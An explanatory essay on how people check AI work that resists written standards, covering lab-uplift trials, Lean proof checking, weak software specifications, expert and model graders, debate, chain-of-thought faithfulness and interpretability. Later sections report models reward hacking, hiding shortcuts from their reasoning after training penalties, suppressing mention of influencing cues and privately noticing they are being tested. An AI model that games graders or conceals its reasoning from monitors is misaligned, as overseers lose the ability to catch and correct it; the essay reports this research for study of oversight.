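Trials are slow compared with model development. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that four new frontier models came out during it. He suggests running such trials about twice a year and using their results to check faster written tests.

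The British institute's findings are more favourable to models. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the institute's internal studies found that beginners with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. They also found that non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The second finding concerns planning, where Zhang and colleagues also saw large gains. The first shows uplift only if similar beginners would have failed without a model, and in Active Site's trial many succeeded at cell culture without one.

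Others object that the trial tested the wrong people. The Effective Altruism Forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that models will help experts before they help beginners, and that help for experts matters more for the worst risks. An expert can spot a wrong answer and knows what to ask next. She also already has the bench skills, so she can apply a good written instruction more readily than a beginner can.

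This is a fair objection to using the trial as a general measure of danger. But a study of experts would not show much about whether written advice can give someone laboratory skill, because experts already have it. It would also be harder to run because, as Righetti notes, experts are harder to recruit than beginners, and success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure.

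### Cameras, live coaches and robots

A model that accepts video and speech might correct a beginner while she works, as a human teacher does. The Los Alamos team tried a version of ChatGPT with these features while designing its pilot. Volunteers generally found it distracting and went back to written instructions. It also kept giving instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The team switched to o1, which worked in text and seemed to avoid this mistake, although people complained that its answers were too long.

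The volunteers tried an early system, so we can infer little from their experience about what a current model could do. A good coach would have to recognise the particular machine and interpret what the beginner sees, including unclear or conflicting results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks that test how well models interpret raw data from routine experiments. A model could do well on these and still be a poor coach, since it would also have to notice a mistake in time and explain the correction to someone whose hands are occupied.

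Robots could remove the need to train a person's hands, but someone would have to turn the movements into a program, much as Matsushita's engineers turned a baker's twist of the dough into ribs in a bread machine. Language models can already write some of these programs. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs that controlled a laboratory's robot and instruments, while the researchers designed the experiments and operated the bench. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes other early projects in which an AI system directs the design of experiments and people do all the physical work.

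## Checking work when the standard cannot be fully written down

The scientists in the laboratory trial could tell whether a beginner's cells were alive without knowing how she had kept them alive. A research proposal offers no such test, and neither does a long mathematical proof that only a few specialists can follow. People check such work in several ways, and each leaves them something to judge:

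| Check | What it needs | What it can establish | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checking by computer | A statement and a proof in a formal language | That the proof establishes the statement | Whether the statement is the one they meant, and whether it matters |
| Waiting for the result | A result that comes soon and does not depend on the advice | What happened after the decision | What would have happened otherwise |
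| Expert verdicts | Several experts who judge separately | How far the experts agree | Whether they share a mistake |
| A model as grader | Work that experts have already marked | How closely the model's marks match theirs | Whether it will grade new work as well |
| A non-expert with help | Arguments or evidence she can assess | Whether she judges better than she did alone | Whether the more persuasive side was right |

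### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians traditionally check a proof by reading it. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, since no researcher can personally verify every result they rely on.

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs mechanically. In Lean, a widely used one, the process goes roughly like this:

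1. Somebody defines the objects involved and states the theorem in Lean's language.
2. A person or a model writes a proof, often using commands that fill in routine steps.
3. Lean expands these commands into a complete proof that leaves no step out.
4. A small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules. It rejects the proof if a step breaks a rule, or if the proof arrives at a different statement from the one in step 1.

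The kernel's developers keep it small because everything depends on it, and de Moura (2026) notes in *Lean* that people can export proofs and check them independently. Independent checking is a sensible precaution because the kernel has had at least one soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept a false statement. An author can also leave a gap by typing "sorry" in place of a proof, or assume the difficult part as an axiom, so a reader has to check that the finished proof depends on neither. *ProofVMM* (2026) summarizes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's proposed criteria. The statement must match a trusted version, the code must compile cleanly and prove exactly that statement, and an independent kernel must accept the proof.

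Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude wrote the proof in 11 days, and it has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile it, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. People can trust the result without reading the whole proof, but someone has to read the formal statement to check that it matches Fermat's Last Theorem.

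### When the formal statement is wrong

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, Buzzard shows how easily a statement can go wrong. He writes Fermat's Last Theorem in two lines of Lean, using "natural numbers" for a, b and c. In Lean these include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean compiles it anyway because it is grammatical.

At least nobody could prove this version. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is harder to notice. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three versions of a theorem about continuous functions on compact sets, such as the numbers from 0 to 1. The theorem is that the function f reaches a maximum somewhere in the set K:

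- The faithful version requires K to contain at least one point, and then claims that ∃x ∀y f(y) ≤ f(x). In words, there is one point x where f is at least as large as at every point y.
- Another version forgets to require that K contains a point. It is false, because an empty set has no point where f could reach a maximum.
- The last version swaps the order, to ∀y ∃x f(y) ≤ f(x). For every point y there is now some point x where f is at least as large, which is trivially true because x can be y itself.

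A model that tries to prove the version without the requirement will fail, and someone may then notice that the requirement is missing. But a model can prove the swapped version in a line or two, and Lean will accept the proof. According to *The Faithfulness Gap*, current systems for translating mathematics into Lean accept all three as valid translations.

A mathematician who knows Lean would usually catch such a mistake by reading the statement, but this gets harder when the statement relies on many new definitions. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large class of algebraic structures. About 5,600 lines of AI-written code define the terms in the statement. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked carefully that the code defines the 26 exceptional groups correctly. He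 considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable because a wrongly defined group would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove. However, the proof gives weaker protection against a mistake that made the theorem easier.

The same problem affects the largest release of AI mathematics so far. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The model could therefore produce papers far faster than mathematicians could read them. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign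 error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction the other two depended on.

None of the three came with Lean code. About 45% of the manuscripts did, but of 290 theorems with code, Xena counts about 38 where the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, claims to settle an algebra problem open since 1960. Its code proves only a corollary, which Buzzard still considers an impressive achievement. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

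A model can help compare the English theorem with the Lean statement. In *AIProver* (2026), a model goes through the English clause by clause and finds the part of the Lean statement that expresses each one. It then looks for anything in the Lean statement that is not in the English, such as an extra assumption. This should catch many errors, but nothing guarantees the model's reading the way the kernel guarantees the proof.

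A correct proof of the right statement may still be of little use to mathematicians. An OpenAI model showed that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call the written proof "mostly incomprehensible", but they consider the version in Lean, a proof-checking program, important because it leaves little doubt that the result is correct. For theorems that nobody seriously doubted, they think a formal proof is valuable only if people can build on it. One team was writing a formal proof of a result on packing spheres when a company produced one with AI. The team discarded the AI's code after finding that cleaning it up was more trouble than starting again. Lean has no test for whether a proof helps anyone understand the subject, and mathematicians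 cannot state one precisely enough to add it.

### Proofs about software

Programmers can also prove that a program meets a specification, a formal description of what it should do. But if the specification is too weak, a useless program can pass. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that should return the largest number in a list. The condition it must meet, called MaxCorrect, requires only that the result is not negative. A program that always returns 0 satisfies this condition, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

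They also measured how much a high verification rate can conceal by reproducing an earlier method in which a model first writes each program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of 164 short problems, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of its programs. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs stated any condition that the result had to meet, and only 1.9% linked such a condition to a separate specification.

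These figures are weak evidence of how well the model can write specifications, because the example in its prompt contained no condition on the result. The test is also strict, since a program can state a good condition without linking it to anything. Still, a company could truthfully have advertised these programs as 99% verified. Vempaty and colleagues' own method requires every program to include the link, but 11.5% of its verified programs on one set of problems and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests.

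One way to find a weak specification is to give it wrong answers and see whether it accepts them, though this catches only the mistakes that somebody thinks to try. For example, MaxCorrect would accept 0 as the maximum of 5, 3 and 7, which shows that it is too weak.

Anthropic and the company Theorem avoided much of this difficulty by choosing a property that hardly anyone would dispute. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that the test programs would not crash on any input up to a set size, including inputs the tests had never tried. Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean, checked the proofs.

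EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the precise limits of the guarantee. The guarantee covers 239 test programs and inputs under 64 megabytes. It assumes that each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, and that a mathematical model of the processor and Linux is accurate. A library that unpacks compressed files could meet all these conditions and still return the wrong file without crashing.

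Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to name the properties they have verified instead of calling software "formally verified". He argues that the proofs themselves don't need review, but that someone must review the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof assistant. He also doubts that anyone can define correctness for the parts of a program closest to its users, such as screen layout, where much depends on taste.

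### Waiting for the result

People can sometimes check a judgement by seeing what happens, without a formal statement or theory of good judgement, as long as they can recognise the outcome. For example, if someone claims that a program has a bug, a single input that crashes the program proves that the bug exists.

Someone still has to check the work. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had listed 23,019 possible security flaws in 281 open-source projects by May 2026. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119. The 90.8% is a fair estimate for the unreviewed flaws only if they resemble the reviewed ones. If the firms started with the most convincing reports, the share of real flaws among the rest is lower.

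Outcomes are much less useful for checking work when they arrive slowly and depend partly on luck. Suppose 20% of the projects one adviser recommends succeed, against 30% for another. An evaluator would need results from about 290 projects for each adviser to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance cutoff. At ten projects a year each, that would take 29 years. Weak effort by a person or a model can go unnoticed when work is this hard to check.

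Advice can also change the outcome used to check it. Suppose a model warns that 100 patients will get worse, and 60 of them would have without treatment. Staff treat all 100, and the treatment works for half of the 60. Only 30 get worse, so the model seems to have been right 30% of the time instead of 60%. The physician who spread typhoid while checking for it had the opposite problem, because his checks caused the illness he predicted.

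A hospital could deal with this by showing staff the warnings for a random half of patients and comparing the two halves. It would learn how often the warnings were right and whether they helped. But doctors could defend such a trial only while they were unsure whether the warnings did any good.

### What expert agreement can show

When the result comes too late or not at all, researchers often ask experts for verdicts. They then measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent judges give the same verdict on the same case.

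The raw percentage can be misleading. If two doctors each call 90% of X-rays harmless, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, even if neither looks at the films. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two doctors agree on 91% of the films, kappa is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. They are halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

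Agreement between experts also limits how well a model can score on a test they have marked. In TASTE, the test of AI safety proposals, other researchers agreed with the expert's choice in an estimated 77% of the 92 pairs, and the best model agreed in 60%. Suppose that each pair has one better proposal and that each researcher picks it with probability a. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement A is:

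A = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives:

a = ½ + ½√(2A − 1)

With A at 0.77, each researcher is right about 87% of the time. A model that is right with probability m matches an expert's choice when both are right or both are wrong:

M = m·a + (1 − m)(1 − a)

Solving for m gives:

m = ½ + (M − ½)/√(2A − 1)

When the model's score M is 60%, the model is right about 64% of the time. Even a perfect model would score only 87%, because the experts are wrong in the other 13% of cases.

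The small number of pairs causes more uncertainty than the experts' mistakes do. The 95% interval for the model's score is:

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 92) = 0.60 ± 0.10

The score could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. By the same formula, the model could be right anywhere from 50% to 77% of the time, so it might be guessing or fairly good.

These calculations rest on several assumptions:

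- One proposal in each pair really is better. This may be false when researchers disagree about how much novelty should count.
- All the researchers are equally accurate. In TASTE, the choices came from people who felt sure, and they may have been right more often than the colleagues who checked them.
- Every pair is equally hard.
- The researchers and the model make their mistakes independently.
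- The pairs are independent of one another. If the same proposal appears in several pairs, the true interval is wider.

The assumption that experts in a field make mistakes independently is the most doubtful, because they often have the same training and read the same papers. Suppose two experts are both right in 50% of cases, both wrong in 27%, and disagree in the rest. They still agree 77% of the time, but each is right in only about 62% of cases. No measure of agreement can distinguish these experts from the ones who are right 87% of the time.

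Asking more experts helps if their mistakes are independent. If three experts are each right 87% of the time, their majority vote is right about 95% of the time. But if the experts share a mistake, adding more of the same kind mostly makes everyone more confident in it. Choosing a different kind of expert brings back a version of the experimenter's regress, since people have to decide who judges well before they know which judgements are good.

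A test like this also cannot show that a model has become better than the experts. A model that copied their mistakes might match 90% of their choices, which is more than the 87% that a model that was always right would match.

### Models as graders

Experts are expensive, so developers often have a model do the grading. Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025) tested in *Idea2Plan* how closely a model's grades match people's. They had models write research plans for ideas from 200 machine-learning papers, and made a rubric of yes-or-no questions for each paper. One question is whether the plan mentions the risk that someone might misuse the results. To test the grading, people graded ten plans for five other papers, and five models then graded the same plans.

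The models gave the same answers as the human graders 84% to 91% of the time, where random answers would have matched 52%. GPT-5-mini said yes too readily, and the graders agreed with only about 78% of its yes answers. GPT-5 was stricter. The graders agreed with 92% of its yes answers, but it missed about 15% of the points they had accepted.

Ten plans are a small sample, and whoever wrote the rubric had made most of the judgements before grading began. Most of the questions are about whether a plan covers a particular point, so answering them is close to a reading test. In TASTE, models had to decide for themselves what mattered in a proposal, and none came close to this level of agreement. Models seem to be good at applying a standard broken into small questions and much worse at judging without such a standard.

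A grader may also share the mistakes of the model it grades. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared many language models' answers and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A grader that makes the same mistake as the writer will pass it, so adding another model as a second grader may not help much. Huang and colleagues used o4-mini both to extract the reference plans behind the rubrics and to grade, so it could have carried any misunderstanding of a paper into both stages. However, eight researchers checked a sample of the plans and rubrics and generally rated them well. In the tutoring experiment, GPT-4o scored replies that followed its own guidance, so part of the improvement may reflect GPT-4o's preferences rather than better tutoring.

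### Training a model against a grader

A grader that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to compare finished answers, but it becomes less reliable when developers use it as the reward in training. Suppose that a model's answers start out like this:

- 60% are good, and the grader passes 90% of them.
- 39% are bad in ordinary ways, and the grader passes 10% of them.
- 1% are bad in a way that exploits a flaw in the grader, which passes all of them.

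The grader is right about 89% of the time, so a test on ordinary answers would hardly reveal the flaw. Suppose each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of answer by its pass rate, then rescales the frequencies to total 100%.

| Rounds of training | Answers that the grader passes | Answers that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 60% |
| 3 | 90% | 98% |
| 20 | 91% | 88% |
| 40 | 95% | 47% |

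At first, training removes the ordinary bad answers and the model improves. After that, only answers that exploit the flaw beat the good ones, and after 40 rounds they make up more than half of all answers. The grader's pass rate rises throughout, so developers who watched only that number would think the model was still improving.

Real training is more complicated, but Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton saw the same pattern in experiments they published in 2022. They used one large grader as a stand-in for the true standard, trained smaller graders to imitate it, and then optimised language models to score well with the smaller graders. The smaller graders' scores kept rising, while the large grader's scores rose and then fell. Developers can limit the damage by stopping early or by having people regularly mark a fresh sample of answers, but people can correct the grader only if they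 can recognise a bad answer.

### Helping non-experts to judge

Some researchers are trying to make non-experts better judges. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues gave people hard exam questions and questions about long texts, along with a chatbot that was often wrong. People who could question the chatbot did better than either the chatbot alone or people working alone. Apparently they rejected some of its bad answers while using the good ones.

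In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a less knowledgeable judge chooses between them. This should help the judge because recognising a flaw that an opponent has pointed out should be easier than finding it. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about stories that the judges could not read. The debaters had read the stories and could quote from them, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and possible answers. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

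These judges had the skill to understand the text but could not see it, and a genuine quotation could settle many questions. A newer experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), comes closer to judging expert work. It used questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries that require specialist knowledge. Debate helped people correct their judgements but did not help the weaker models. People who were less confident at the start benefited more, and those who were very confident after the debate were more likely to be right. Confidence after the debate may therefore help identify which verdicts to trust, but ten discoveries are too few to show how far the result extends to other subjects.

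By contrast, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate did help weak judges. It used their verdicts as rewards for training a stronger model rather than to help a person reach an answer, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. It also describes experiments from 2025 that compared four games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one. Debate worked best for a given difference in strength, but all four games worked less well as the stronger model improved.

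Judges in these experiments choose between answers that the experimenters already know to be right or wrong. For a research proposal, nobody knows the answer yet, and the best objection to it may be hard to state as an argument. The gravitational-wave physicists dismissed the fringe paper partly because its style was wrong in ways they could not fully describe. In a debate, a model defending the paper could ask for a specific error, and a judge from outside the field might side with the model if the physicists could not name one.

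## Whether a model's stated reasons can be trusted

A person who cannot check a verdict by its result can still ask for the reasons behind it. She can check some of those reasons herself. If a reviewer objects that a proposed experiment has too few patients, she can do the calculation, and it does not matter how the reviewer thought of the objection. But a decision about whether a project deserves a year of work usually weighs many things at once, so she cannot reconstruct it from the few facts she can check. She has to rely on the reviewer's account of what decided it, which helps her only if it is true. The account would mislead her if, for example, the reviewer blamed the project's design but turned it down because he had never heard of the university.

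### What people say moved them

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often give false reasons for what they do without lying. In one experiment, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. When the experimenters asked why, shoppers praised the knit or workmanship. Nobody mentioned the position, and when the experimenters suggested that it had mattered, almost everyone denied it.

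In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and later named a product of a certain kind, such as a detergent. Students who had memorised "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide". Across all the words tested, such pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. Students tended to explain that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows then tried to find out where such explanations come from. They had 128 students read a job application from a woman called Jill and rate her intelligence, likeability and other qualities. Versions of the file differed in details such as whether she had spilled coffee during an interview, and the experimenters compared ratings across versions to measure each detail's real effect. The students' reports of what had influenced them mostly did not match the real effects, but they closely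 matched the guesses of people who had never read the file.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people infer the causes of their judgements, as an outsider would, from common ideas about what is likely to influence someone, rather than observing those causes. These ideas are sometimes right. The students, for example, were accurate about what had affected their ratings of Jill's intelligence, probably because everyone knows that good grades suggest intelligence.

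Critics found several weaknesses in this work. Nisbett and Wilson never clearly defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. Each student read only one version of Jill's file, so she had no way of knowing how she would have rated Jill without the coffee. Two psychologists reanalysed the data with a statistical test they considered more suitable and found clear evidence that the students did have some access to what had influenced them. The shoppers may also have been partly right. If they inspected the stockings from left to right and each new pair seemed slightly better, a shopper who said that the last pair felt smoother was correctly reporting the impression that decided her choice, even though she did not know what had caused that impression.

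Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, treats Nisbett and Wilson's dispute with Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon as typical of how polarised psychologists were about introspection. Ericsson and Simon thought the accuracy of a report depends on what researchers ask for and when. People who think aloud while solving a problem can report what they are attending to, but they are much less reliable when they explain afterwards why they did something. In a later comparison, accounts that people gave afterwards contained a good deal of forgetting or invention in every task, which supported the second point.

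Experts also have trouble reporting their own reasons accurately. Goldberg's psychologists believed in complicated patterns that added little to their accuracy, and Clancey's physicians gave reasons they had clearly not been using. An expert's explanation is therefore a weak benchmark for a model's. If developers reward a model for explaining its answers the way an expert would, they train it to sound like an expert, even though the expert may be mistaken about her own reasons.

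### Changing the question

A faithful explanation names what caused the answer, while a merely plausible one sounds right without doing so. A faithful explanation can still describe a bad judgement. If a model rejects a proposal because the author is unknown, and says so, the explanation is faithful but the editor should ignore the verdict.

Researchers usually test faithfulness with a method much like the one Nisbett and Bellows used:

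1. They give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask the same question again with an added cue that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the answer that the cue suggests.
4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges that the cue played a part.

The result is a simple ratio:

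acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue / all switched answers

If a cue changes 40 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 10 of them, the rate is 25%. Researchers can test the same model on both versions of a question without it remembering one when it answers the other, which psychologists could not do with the students who read about Jill.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of cue on two models that write out their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the same six kinds of cue on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested three commercial models on medical questions and found that a hint pointing to a wrong answer changed between 72% and 82% of the answers, depending on the model.

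| Test | Models | How often the explanation acknowledged the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young, 2026 | 12 downloadable models | 39.7% to 89.9% |
| *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, misleading hints | Claude | 51% |
| *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, misleading hints | ChatGPT and Gemini | Almost never |

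The rates vary too much for anyone to say how faithful language models are in general. In Young's test, a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The kind of cue also mattered, as models acknowledged an appeal to consistency in 35.5% of cases and an appeal to someone else's opinion in 53.9%. Young also describes an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%.

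Some of the variation comes from the marking. If a model writes "the professor suggests C, but let me work it out", and then gives other reasons for choosing C, one marker may count this as acknowledging the cue and another may not. When Young applied three automatic marking methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates of acknowledgement differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For cues about someone else's opinion, agreement between methods was sometimes hardly better than chance, with a kappa as low as 0.06.

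Users may also see less than researchers do. A keyword search found mentions of the cue in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the cue's influence but suppress mention of it. Final answers are also much shorter than the reasoning, so the models may have left out some mentions simply because they were summarising. Either way, a doctor who reads only the final answer will often miss that her own mistaken suggestion has changed it.

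The test has a deeper limitation when the judgement is tacit, because researchers can only test for causes they already suspect. An editor could change a research proposal's named university, fashionable terms or length and see whether the model's verdict changes. But she would not know what to change if the cause were as hard to describe as the fringe paper's style. The model might acknowledge every cue she tested and still omit the one that most affected its verdict.

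Other tests change the reasoning instead of the question. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's chain of thought short or inserted mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the reasoning probably did not produce it. They found that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied a great deal from task to task. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted a thought in the reasoning, for example that the model should leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had taken up his name. Such thoughts changed what the models wrote, but the models did not disclose this. So even when the written reasoning affects an answer, asking the model about it afterwards may not reveal the effect. Ericsson and Simon had made much the same distinction between thinking aloud and explaining later.

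### When training penalises the reasoning

Reinforcement learning sometimes teaches a model reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task. For example, a model might write a program that recognises the test cases instead of one that solves the problem. If the model describes such a plan in its chain of thought, developers can catch it by reading. They could also penalise the model for describing such plans, but this may only teach it to leave them out.

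*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

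Someone who looked for shortcuts by reading the reasoning would have missed about one in nine at first and more than one in three later. They would also have seen fewer suspicious terms, a sign that the problem was going away. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

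A model can avoid such a penalty by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them. If shortcuts still earn points, attempts that take one without mentioning it score highest, and training makes them more common. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Developers can cause the same problem without penalising shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with a common penalty that keeps a model close to its behaviour before reinforcement learning. With this penalty, models learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described honest attempts to solve the problem. One plausible explanation is that the original model would rarely have written out a plan to cheat, so ordinary-looking reasoning avoided the penalty.

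Written reasoning can still help catch problems even if it is incomplete. On a hard enough task, a model may need to write down its intermediate steps to get the answer, and a reader can then follow them. This safeguard weakens as models learn to do more without writing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Gong and colleagues' best models sorted research pitches without writing any steps, so some judgements may never have depended on them.

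### Reading the network's activity

Researchers can also look for the cause of an answer inside the network, a field called interpretability. Like an embedding, a model's activity at each layer marks a point in a space with many dimensions, and a concept often corresponds roughly to a direction in this space. Suppose that an editor suspects a model of favouring proposals from famous universities, although its explanations never mention this. A researcher could test it as follows:

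1. Give the model many pairs of proposals that differ only in whether the university is famous, and record the activity h at one layer.
2. Find the direction v that separates the two groups:

   v = average h for famous universities − average h for unknown ones

3. Check on new proposals that activity lies further along v when the university is famous.
4. Change the activity while the model is judging a proposal, using a positive k to push it towards "famous" and a negative k to push it away:

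   h′ = h + k × v

5. See whether the verdict changes, and whether unrelated answers stay the same.

If the verdict improves as k rises, the model's explanations have probably left out a cause. The researcher cannot stop after the third step, because the network may contain information about the university without using it in the verdict. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that tools that read a concept from a network's activity detect correlations, not causes. Even the last step can mislead, because a strong enough intervention may change the answer through a mechanism the model does not normally use, as the Eiffel Tower edits may have done.

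The editor could have tested this suspicion more simply by changing the university's name in the text. Examining a model's internal activity is more useful when the suspected cause is harder to add or remove, as when a model behaves well because it has noticed that it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that translates this activity into text. One copy of the model describes the activity in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for a close reconstruction.

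Anthropic used the tool while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but did not write this down. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods, which was necessary because the tool's training rewards descriptions from which the activity can be rebuilt but does not directly require them to be true. A description that reads well may therefore raise the same doubts as a chain of thought.

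Interpretability tools can also find explanations where there is nothing to explain. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses to the people's emotions, because they had deliberately skipped the correction for making many comparisons. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods give plausible explanations even of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is. An auditor could first run her tool on a random network and distrust any result that looks equally convincing there.

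Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. On 3 December 2026 it announced that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors built on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier and explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

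Some researchers still pursue the larger aim. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread early evidence as showing that single neurons do several unrelated jobs. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars, and he now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. In a preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of what he calls neuron poles have one main job and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. He offers this as a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review report, quotes two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center holds that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work internally.

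Even if Cammarata is right about single neurons, an editor would still need to know how thousands of them combine to produce a verdict on a particular proposal. For an audit, though, she may often need to know only whether a few forbidden or embarrassing causes, such as the author's fame, affected the verdict. Researchers can already test for some of these one at a time.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

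A network's activity can also contain knowledge that people lack. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and became better than any human player. It could not explain its moves because it output only moves and estimates of who was winning. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to extract some of its knowledge and teach it to four of the world's best grandmasters.

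They first looked for directions in AlphaZero's activity that separated positions on a strong line of play from positions on a weaker one. Each direction was a candidate for a concept, and they put the candidates through two tests:

- Novelty: they compared the patterns of activity that AlphaZero's own games and human games produced, and kept concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better.
- Teachability: they trained another AI agent on positions that strongly showed the concept, then checked whether it had learned to apply the concept to other positions.

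The four grandmasters first chose moves in a set of positions as a baseline. They then had a fixed amount of time to study examples of each concept, along with part of AlphaZero's search showing the continuations it considered. Finally, they chose moves in new positions that called for the same concepts. The researchers scored them by how often they picked AlphaZero's move, and all four improved on their baseline.

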